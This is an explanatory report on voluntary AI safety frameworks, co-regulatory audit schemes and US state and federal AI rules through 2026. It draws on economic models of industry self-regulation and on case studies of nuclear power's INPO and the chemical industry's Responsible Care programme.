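# Voluntary AI safety frameworks and co-regulatory evaluation schemes as alternatives to legislation

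## What separates self-regulation, co-regulation and legislation?

Voluntary AI safety frameworks are policies in which companies that build advanced AI set out how they will test their systems, secure them and limit the harm they could do. Co-regulatory schemes divide that work between companies, private assessors and a public authority. Governments have used both in place of legislation, and sometimes alongside it. In the United States, several arrangements now apply to a large developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI: its own published safety policy, a testing agreement with the federal government, a pledge one of its leaders signed at the White House in September 2026, and statutes passed in California, New York and Illinois.

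Most of these arrangements cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers have mostly used a model's training computation as a proxy for its capability. Training is the process of adjusting a model's numerical parameters on large amounts of data. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's heaviest duties start at a tenth of that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of AI rules, cites estimates that as of May 2026 only three models exceeded California's threshold, with about fifteen more between the two.

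The proxy is also incomplete because developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Existing thresholds take no account of this, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*. Under President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer cannot work out from the published order whether its model counts, so it has to ask.

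An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator might give a model a program with a known security flaw and see whether it can break in. An audit is an outside party's check of a company's claims, controls or compliance against a stated standard. An auditor might never test the model, and might instead check whether the company ran the evaluations it promised and whether anyone acted on the results. The September 2026 White House accord does not separate the two roles. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* describes the accord's outside checker as an "external auditor or evaluator".

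### Four questions

Four questions sort the arrangements. Who writes the rules? Who checks compliance? Who can punish a breach? And may a company stay out?

Under self-regulation, companies write the rules, check compliance and decide what follows a breach, either alone or together. Under legislation, a legislature passes a statute that binds every company within its scope, and a public authority enforces it. Co-regulation falls between the two. Companies or private bodies write some of the rules or do some of the checking, and a public authority approves or supervises their work or enforces the rules.

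A scheme is not self-regulation just because it is optional. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes this point about federal model testing. It argues that a review lets government and industry exchange information about risks, whereas accountability usually needs standards, transparency, independent evaluation and some way to compare conduct with commitments. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation programmes, so it has an interest in keeping the term respectable, but the point still holds because voluntary testing can provide someone to check a model without setting a clear rule or specifying a penalty.

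The table applies the questions to seven arrangements, some of which have parts that start only in later years.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules? | Who checks? | Who can punish a breach? | May a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety framework, where no statute requires one | The company | The company, plus outside evaluators if it wants them | The company itself | Yes |
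| White House accord, September 2026 | The White House and six companies; the companies are to set detailed standards | Internal teams, a board committee and an outside auditor | No one | Yes |
| Federal testing under Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, with developers | Federal agencies | No one, under the order | Yes, on paper |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for auditors; auditors propose their methods | A state-designated private auditor | The agency can drop an auditor; developers face no penalty | Yes |
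| EU code of practice | Expert-led working groups, with company input | The company, usually an outside evaluator, and the EU's AI Office | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes from the code, no from the Act |
| California's SB 53 | The state lists topics; each company writes the content | The company, which also reports to a state office | The state Attorney General | No, if it is over the thresholds |
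| Illinois's SB 315 | The state lists topics; each company writes the content | The company and, from 2028, an independent auditor every year | The state Attorney General | No, if it is over the thresholds |

The accord's row in the table is the sparsest for such a formal agreement. Six companies signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But it contains no penalties, and it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The "who checks?" cell therefore makes the auditing look more settled than it is.

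General law still applies when a scheme is voluntary. BBB National Programs notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, has already pursued companies over unsubstantiated claims about AI without any AI-specific statute.

### Optional statutes and compulsory promises

A scheme can be partly voluntary and partly statutory, though people often talk as if it must be one or the other. California has passed two laws that combine the two in opposite ways.

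SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates an optional audit by statute. It instructs California's Government Operations Agency to designate private assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must set application requirements, criteria for independence, and procedures for suspending assessors for misconduct. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. These duties fall on the agency and the assessors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of building or running AI in the state. A State Senate press release promoting the bill accurately called it a "voluntary flexible framework".

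Developers get little in return for volunteering for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier draft, among the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered a safe harbour, a legal rule that gives a company some protection from liability if it meets a stated standard. The developer of a certified model would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so in a suit for injury or property damage the court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators removed this clause, which would have kept the audit optional but might have made it hard for a company's lawyers to recommend against one.

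A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It bars unregistered auditors from selling or carrying out audits of the controls that companies need for compliance with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the start date is January 2029, though Newsom has since brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. An audit can therefore be optional for the developer but heavily regulated for the auditor, so whether a company may stay out depends on which of the two it is.

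The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, September 2025) is compulsory, but companies write most of the rules they must follow. It requires a large frontier developer (one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year) to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it secures the model against theft, and whether it uses outside assessors.

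The statute leaves the answers to developers, so two developers could set quite different danger thresholds and both comply. A developer can also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The state can still hold a developer to the framework it has published. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance (unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith), and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty.

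In the bill's findings, the California Legislature explained that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. In terms of the four questions, SB 53 still lets companies write their own frameworks but changes who can punish them and who may stay out. Illinois's SB 315 also changes who checks them. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), it adds a yearly third-party audit from January 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

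Executive Order 14409 is harder to place, because the answer to the fourth question may differ between law and practice. One section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), this effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security.

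The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. That seems too strong as a description of the order, which creates no permit and no power to block a release; the export controls were a separate measure. It is more persuasive as a description of a company's position, because any developer thinking of declining a federal test now has to consider what else the government might do. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, since the White House went over the testing framework with companies in August 2026 but did not publish it.

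### Substitutes, precursors and supplements

The four questions describe a scheme at one moment. They leave out its relation to legislation, which can take three forms.

A substitute is a voluntary scheme that takes the place of a law. Federal testing under the executive order is the clearest American example, because the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Judging a substitute fairly means comparing it with the law that would otherwise exist. People argue about substitutes so much partly because that law is hypothetical.

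A supplement fills in the details of an existing law. The EU's AI Act places four duties on developers of the most powerful models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. As CSIS explains, the Act words these broadly and gives no specific compliance measures, so legislators left the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The code is voluntary in a weaker sense than the White House accord, because a company that refuses to sign the code still has the four duties, while a company that stays out of the accord has none.

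A precursor comes before a law and shapes it. Company safety frameworks look like precursors of SB 53, and the bill's findings come close to stating this. Wider evidence also fits this view. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU code and a set of international company pledges, and found that all nine call for writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. The most demanding state bills failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

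The voluntary practice may not have caused the statutes. According to CSIS, many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft all these documents between 2023 and 2025, and ideas travelled in several directions. A company may also adopt a framework because it expects a law, in which case the prospect of legislation led to the voluntary framework.

The same scheme can hold different positions in different places and years. In California, a developer's safety framework was a precursor to legislation until SB 53 made it a legal duty. At the federal level, where there is no equivalent statute, the same framework is still a substitute. The accord is deliberately ambiguous. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but commits no one to doing so. For now it functions as a substitute, whatever its signatories intended, but it would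 become a precursor if Congress enacted the four steps.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

CSIS gives the dates for the events up to the end of 2025.

- Autumn 2023: President Joe Biden issues Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for models above 10²⁶ operations. Trump later revokes it.
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- June 2024: The European Union enacts its AI Act.
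- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a much stricter Californian bill that would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315, which makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report.
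- 9 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the White House accord.

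## When does an industry regulate itself before a law exists?

Leading AI companies signed safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen months before California made safety frameworks compulsory. Economists and political scientists explain such behaviour with theories developed mostly for polluting industries. The central idea is that companies sometimes pay to restrain themselves when no law yet requires it, because doing so makes a more expensive law less likely.

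### When a voluntary programme pays

Let V be what a voluntary programme costs an industry, and L what the law would cost it. The chance of the law is p₀ if the industry does nothing and p₁ if it adopts the programme. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p₀L. Adopting the programme costs V for certain, plus p₁L in case the law comes anyway. The programme therefore pays if

V < (p₀ − p₁)L.

Suppose a voluntary programme costs an industry 30 (V) and a law would cost it 100 (L). If the programme cuts the chance of the law from 0.6 to 0.2, the industry expects to pay 50 with the programme (30 plus 20) and 60 without it, so it regulates itself. If the chance falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the industry expects to pay 40 with the programme (30 plus 10) and 30 without it, so it waits. The programme cuts the risk by two-thirds in both cases, but in the second the initial risk is too low for that reduction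 to justify the programme's cost.

This incentive to move early depends on how much the companies' own conduct changes the chance of a law. If the legislature is certain to act whatever companies do, they have no reason of this kind to move early. The condition also slightly understates the case for voluntary programmes, because it counts V in full even if the law passes. If work on the programme counted towards compliance, the expected costs with the programme would fall to 44 and 37, though neither decision would change.

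An industry can make a law less likely by regulating itself first. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that campaigning for a law is expensive, so people who want one will organise only if they expect to gain enough. Companies can discourage them by making conditions tolerable without a law. As evidence, the paper uses membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and finds that a greater threat led firms to release less toxic material. Conservationists are also customers and neighbours, though, so membership may partly reflect other kinds of pressure.

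*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides more direct evidence from experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

### Bargaining under a threat

A government can also use the threat of legislation deliberately. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator negotiating with a firm, or with an industry's representative, over how much pollution to cut. If the talks fail, legislation may follow. A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), reports that with a single firm there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off, partly because a flexible agreement can be cheaper to comply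 with than a statute.

The threat of a law also affects how much an industry will agree to do. An industry facing a 0.6 chance of a law that would cost it 100 should accept any deal that costs less than 60 and removes the threat. At a 0.3 chance, that limit falls to 30. Segerson and Miceli accordingly find that abatement generally increases as a law becomes more likely. A high enough probability can raise abatement to the socially optimal level, although they stress that this is not guaranteed.

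Political scientists call this background threat the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means a government's power to impose a rule. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) found that in European environmental policy, the threat of legislation made industries willing to regulate themselves. But a credible threat does not always work. Meyer describes a case in intermodal transport (moving freight by a combination of ship, rail and road) where the threat did not have the predicted effect, even though the industry thought the European Commission's threat to legislate was very credible and European institutions had a fair amount of control over the private process.

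A threat changes behaviour only if companies believe that good conduct will spare them. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) address this by recommending that a regulator have a pyramid of responses, with mild, frequent interventions at the bottom and severe, rare ones at the top. The regulator should move up the pyramid when an industry fails and back down when it improves. They call this tit-for-tat, a strategy that is "provokable but forgiving". In the condition above, being provokable raises p₀ and being forgiving lowers p₁, and both widen the gap that makes a programme worthwhile. They also argue that the more severe the top of the pyramid, the less often a regulator will need to use it.

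The argument also depends on a hierarchy of lesser sanctions, which Braithwaite calls crucial in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. Before a law exists, a government often lacks these, because a legislature can only pass a statute or not, and passing one may take years. The government may be able to use powers created for other purposes, as the US government did when it put export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, but those powers were not designed to reward or punish companies for how well they keep safety promises.

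One of the book's intermediate steps is "enforced self-regulation". Each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the authority enforces them if the firm fails to. California's SB 53 resembles this, except that no official has to approve a company's framework before it takes effect.

### A likelier law can mean less self-regulation

Several scholars reviewed by Segerson (2018) argue that voluntary approaches work best under a strong regulatory threat. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that this is not always true, even when companies care only about avoiding a law.

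In the model, an industry can reduce harm by an amount e at a cost of e². The socially best reduction is 0.5, which a law would require. An advocacy group must spend k to get a bill introduced, and the bill passes with probability q. The group's expected gain from campaigning is q(0.5 − e), the chance of passage times the improvement over what the industry already does. If this gain is no greater than k, the group does not campaign. The smallest reduction that prevents a campaign is therefore e = 0.5 − k/q. The industry will make this reduction if it costs less than 0.25q, the expected cost of waiting for the law.

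With k = 0.05, their formulas give the following results.

| Chance that a bill passes (q) | Reduction needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that reduction | Expected cost of waiting | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since no one campaigns |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Acts, modestly |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Waits |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Acts, almost as much as the law would require |

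The industry regulates itself when a bill will probably fail, because a small concession is enough to dissuade advocates from campaigning. It also does so when the bill will almost certainly pass, because it will bear most of the cost anyway and can save a little by moving first. In between, satisfying the advocates is expensive and the bill may well fail, so the industry risks legislation instead. Raising q, the probability that the bill passes, from 0.15 to 0.5 would make this industry stop regulating itself.

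Companies may also be unsure how easily their opponents can organise. Lyon and Maxwell simulated this by spreading the group's possible campaign costs around an average, with q at 0.9. When the average was 0.17, more uncertainty raised the industry's reduction from 0.32 to 0.37, because it became worthwhile to guard against a group with low costs. When the average was 0.05, more uncertainty lowered the reduction from 0.45 to 0.39. The lowest possible campaign cost was then zero, and only meeting the full legal standard would have deterred a group with that cost, so the industry reduced only enough to deter a group with high costs.

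AI companies have had good reason to be uncertain about legislation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that voluntary action may surge early, subside, and then surge again as an issue matures and a law becomes more likely. The AI timeline does not confirm their model, because a model that allows for more action, less action or none is hard to contradict with one industry's history. The model does explain how companies might rationally make promises while a law still looks remote.

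### Shared reputation

Some companies regulate themselves when there is no strong threat of legislation, and *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* concludes from such cases that pre-emption cannot be the only motive. Another motive is to protect the industry's reputation, which Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat as a commons, a resource that all members share and any of them can damage. Customers, investors and other outsiders cannot easily tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they often judge the whole industry by one firm's accident.

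The financial studies that Barnett and King cite suggest that one company's mistakes also hurt its rivals. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. In their own study of the US chemical industry, Barnett and King found that accidents harmed other firms more after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up a self-regulatory programme.

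This motive can operate without any threat of legislation, although governments can add to it. Barnett and King give the example of the US government charging all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out who had filled them. AI companies may be in a similar position. Few customers can judge how well a developer has tested its model, and an accident with one chatbot could easily put them off another. By the same logic, a developer that could prove it was safer than its rivals would no longer share their reputation, so careful companies might prefer a credible outside audit to a common code that makes everyone look alike.

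### Free-riding

The adoption condition treats an industry as if it were a single company. Now suppose that V = 30 and L = 100 are the costs to each firm, that every firm has joined, and that the chance of the law is 0.2. If one firm leaves, the programme becomes a little less convincing and the chance of the law rises to 0.25. The firm saves 30 and its expected cost from the law rises by only 5, so it is better off leaving. Every other firm has the same incentive, but if they all leave, the chance of the law returns to 0.6 and each firm's expected cost is 60, compared with 50 if they had all stayed.

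A firm in this position stays only if leaving would raise the chance of the law by at least V/L, or 30 percentage points here. Having few firms helps but may not be enough. If only two firms had joined and each accounted for half of the fall in that chance from 0.6 to 0.2, either would save 30 by leaving and lose only 20 from the higher chance of the law. A small group holds together more easily if legislators react sharply to the first defection. The experiments on voters, activists and officials suggest that they might, since unanimous programmes had the strongest effect. One company's absence is also much easier to notice among six than among six hundred.

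Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, show that a voluntary programme can survive free-riding. In their example, two identical firms emit 10 units of pollution each, and a regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16. If the firms miss the target, the regulator will tax emissions at $4 a unit. A firm that emits e units makes a profit of 100 − (10 − e)² before tax. The table lists firm 1's profit first, then firm 2's.

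| | Firm 2 joins | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 joins | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If both firms join, each can earn more (100) by leaving. But if one stays out, the other earns more by making the whole cut alone (84) than by letting the tax come in (64), so one firm meets the target for both. With more firms, Dawson and Segerson find that the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members prefer volunteering to paying the tax. Each member stays because the programme would fail if it left.

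In the pollution case, self-regulation depends on two features that AI safety lacks. First, the regulator has set a target of 16 units, and everyone knows that missing it triggers the tax. AI has no such target, so a company thinking of leaving a voluntary programme can hope to do so without consequences. Second, a polluter can make up for a rival by cutting its own emissions further, whereas an AI developer cannot make a rival's untested model safe by testing its own model more. Partial participation could therefore be enough to meet a pollution target, but in AI it could leave the most dangerous developer outside the programme.

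Sanctions are the most direct remedy. In the example with the 0.05 rise, any penalty above 25 would make leaving unprofitable. Finding someone to impose it is difficult because, as Barnett and King point out, antitrust law in many industries forbids a central body from controlling and punishing its members. King and Lenox (2000) studied the chemical industry's programme and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

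A shared reputation gives firms a strong reason to want their rivals to follow safety rules, but not always enough reason to follow the rules themselves. A firm that drops its safety programme bears only its own part of the damage from an accident, and its rivals bear the rest. Suppose dropping the programme would save a firm more than 10 but less than 30, and would raise the chance of an accident by two percentage points. If an accident would cost the firm 1,500, its expected loss would rise by 30, so it would keep the programme. If the accident would instead cost the firm 500 and its rivals 1,000, the firm's expected loss would rise by only 10, so it would drop the programme.

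Even so, firms sometimes stay in a scheme when, by this calculation, they would gain more by leaving. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data from the chemical industry to test whether firms take part to preserve a generally useful institution or to get benefits reserved for participants. The evidence fitted the first explanation better.

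### Is the public better off?

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, advocates gain when the industry pre-empts them. In the last row of the first table, a bill has a 0.9 chance of passing. If the industry did nothing, a group that campaigned would expect a payoff of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.40. The industry's voluntary effort gives the group 0.44 without a campaign, and the industry saves money too.

That result depends on advocates being able to see exactly what they are getting, and on the industry being unable to take it back. Lyon and Maxwell assume that voluntary action is a sunk investment, which is roughly true of a filter on a chimney. But a company can rewrite a safety policy, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it followed the old version.

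Suppose instead that a programme may protect people less than it appears to. For example, suppose a law would prevent harm worth 200, and the programme cuts the chance that the law passes from 0.6 to 0.2. Without the programme, the expected protection is 0.6 × 200 = 120. With it, the expected protection is 40 from the law, plus whatever the programme prevents in the 80 per cent of cases where no law passes. To make up the shortfall of 80, the programme has to prevent harm worth 100 in those cases, half as much as the law would.

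Companies can benefit from a programme that does not meet that standard. They gain 10 from any programme that costs 30 and lowers the chance of the law to 0.2, even if it prevents almost no harm. If the law was unlikely from the start, and the programme lowered its chance only from 0.3 to 0.1, the programme would have to prevent harm of just 44 to leave the public better off. But the companies would not adopt it, because a programme costing 30 does not pay in that case.

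Compliance costs also matter, and economists disagree about whether voluntary agreements are efficient. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, models a contest between green and industry lobbies over a pollution quota, and finds that an agreement always emerges that improves welfare and is more efficient than the quota. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, warns that some agreements may raise compliance costs and reduce social welfare. Dawson and Segerson give an example of how costs can rise. A voluntary agreement and a tax both cut pollution to 16 units, but the two firms together make $184 under the agreement, where one firm makes all the cuts, and $192 before tax under the tax, where they share the cuts. The firms still prefer the agreement because it spares them the tax.

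A voluntary programme is most likely to help the public when the law it displaces was unlikely to pass, slow to arrive or badly designed, and when outsiders can check what companies are doing. Ayres and Braithwaite would give citizen groups a formal role in regulation, because close cooperation between agencies and companies can turn into capture, where the agency comes to serve the industry. That role might also help advocates judge whether a promise is worth giving up a law for.

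### Useful laws and irreversible harms

All this assumes that a law only costs companies money. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that businesses do not always want to prevent regulation, and may regulate themselves to raise rivals' costs or influence future rules. Suppose a law would cost a company that already tests its models thoroughly 20, and a careless rival 100. The first company would gain nothing by spending 30 to prevent the law, and might welcome it if it slowed the rival down.

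A programme can also be worth running without making a law any less likely. If the chance of a law stays at 0.6, a programme that costs 30 is worthwhile if it cuts the cost of the eventual law from 100 to below 50, perhaps because legislators copy what companies already do. This explanation fits SB 53 at least as well as pre-emption does, because California passed a law that lets each company write its own framework.

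The most problematic assumption for AI is that a government can put things right later. In Dawson and Segerson's model, if the firms miss their target, the regulator imposes the tax and pollution falls to the level the regulator wanted. Tit-for-tat also requires the regulator to observe a failure before responding. With many kinds of pollution, trying the voluntary route first means a few more years of dirty air or water if it fails. If an AI failure killed a great many people, or put a dangerous model permanently beyond anyone's control, the response would come too late.

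Companies will also give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than they could pay. Suppose that choosing a voluntary programme over a law adds a 1-in-200 chance each year of an accident that would cost the public 20,000. The expected public loss is 100 a year, but a company that would be bankrupt after losing 1,000 has an expected loss of only 5 a year.

A shared reputation does not solve this problem, because companies often recognise what they share only after something goes wrong. Barnett and King cite Maine's lobster fishers, who began to regulate themselves after their fishery had collapsed and important canneries had closed.

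## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

The US nuclear industry, the US chemical industry and Maine's lobster fishers set up serious self-regulation only after a disaster. Congress imposed it on stockbrokers in the 1930s, after the Wall Street crash. Of the nuclear, chemical and stockbroking schemes, the chemical industry's had the weakest sanctions but has by far the best statistical evidence, because most chemical companies stayed out and economists could compare members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* that in other concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join at once, which makes a programme's effect hard to isolate. Judgements about self-regulation in nuclear power and stockbroking therefore rest mostly on case studies and known failures.

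### Nuclear power: INPO

In March 1979, a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission on the accident wanted strict government standards but warned that meeting them "does not guarantee safety", and told the industry to set and police its own standards as well. Nuclear operators established the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

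INPO's standards cover management and attitudes as well as equipment. An industry advisory group and INPO's staff wrote one set together, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors every 24 months at the time of the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The reactors were at 66 sites and run by 26 utilities. An inspection team usually has about 20 members. Some are full-time inspectors, but many are on loan from the utilities and help run nuclear plants themselves.

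INPO relies heavily on embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year in which chief executives see plants ranked from best to worst. Claims Journal (2010) describes compulsory meetings where executives responsible for poorly performing plants must tell their peers how they will improve them. The grades also affect insurance rates. Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, lists this among the reasons INPO works, along with confidentiality, which means the public cannot see the grades.

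INPO can also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000 INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of INPO, judged it a surprising success. Rees may well be right, but INPO's effect is hard to isolate because Three Mile Island also led to changes in government regulation and there were no similar plants outside INPO to compare. Later assessments have drawn on the same evidence. When StoneTurn reviewed safety at nuclear sites for a federal commission, it could not arrange a meeting with INPO and relied on Rees's book and a presentation by INPO's chief executive.

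The system has also had at least one alarming failure. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. NRC inspectors had prepared an emergency shutdown order the previous autumn, but senior officials held off issuing it, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. Two decades of peer inspection and a regulator with the power to close the plant had both failed to catch the problem in good time.

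### Chemicals: Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

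The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. These set out what companies should do but included no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper, as King and Lenox observe. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

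King and Lenox tested whether this was enough using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Members numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

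Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, but the decline sped up after 1990 because of firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned campaigners' attention towards non-members. They also describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike.

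Members may have improved slowly because of the kind of firm that joined. A company with pollution that is hard to reduce has more reason to want a trade association's help, and might have made slow progress anyway. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that removed any fixed differences between firms, and the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This test was weak because it relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox concluded with some confidence that the programme had not sped up improvement, but were more cautious about saying that the programme had slowed it down.

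Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, dealt with selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences that would push a firm to join without changing pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local political pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care would then cost Dow less, because it would already be doing some of the required work. Its Louisiana plant would also enter the programme, although nothing had changed there. If plants that enter this way pollute more than comparable plants outside, the programme is a likely cause.

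Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent on average. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so joining cancelled out nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. Their earlier draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to plant size, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that a company such as Dow does not apply what its engineers learn at a plant in one state to its plants in another. But neither the paper nor the draft found that membership reduced pollution on average.

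### Did outside certification rescue the programme?

The strongest evidence in Responsible Care's favour comes from the same two economists. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by 69 per cent, or about three per 100 plants each year. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate dropped to 0.66 per 100 plants. Even at the lower rate, the estimated savings were $180 million a year.

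The larger estimate is uncertain because it assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution made firms more likely to join but had no separate effect on accidents. A firm under that pressure might have become more careful generally. But if both sets of findings are roughly right, the programme reduced accidents without reducing pollution, possibly because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. An AI code might likewise do more to prevent failures that hurt developers themselves than harms that fall on everyone else.

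The industry responded to its critics by requiring members to be certified by independent auditors. It announced the requirement in 2002, launched it in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits. Meanwhile, government rules had expanded to cover 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

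Andrew King himself credited the industry with changing. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that it resisted at first, then replaced the programme's leadership and created a system for verifying members' compliance and disciplining them. His later research found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste.

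Studies of certification itself have been less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

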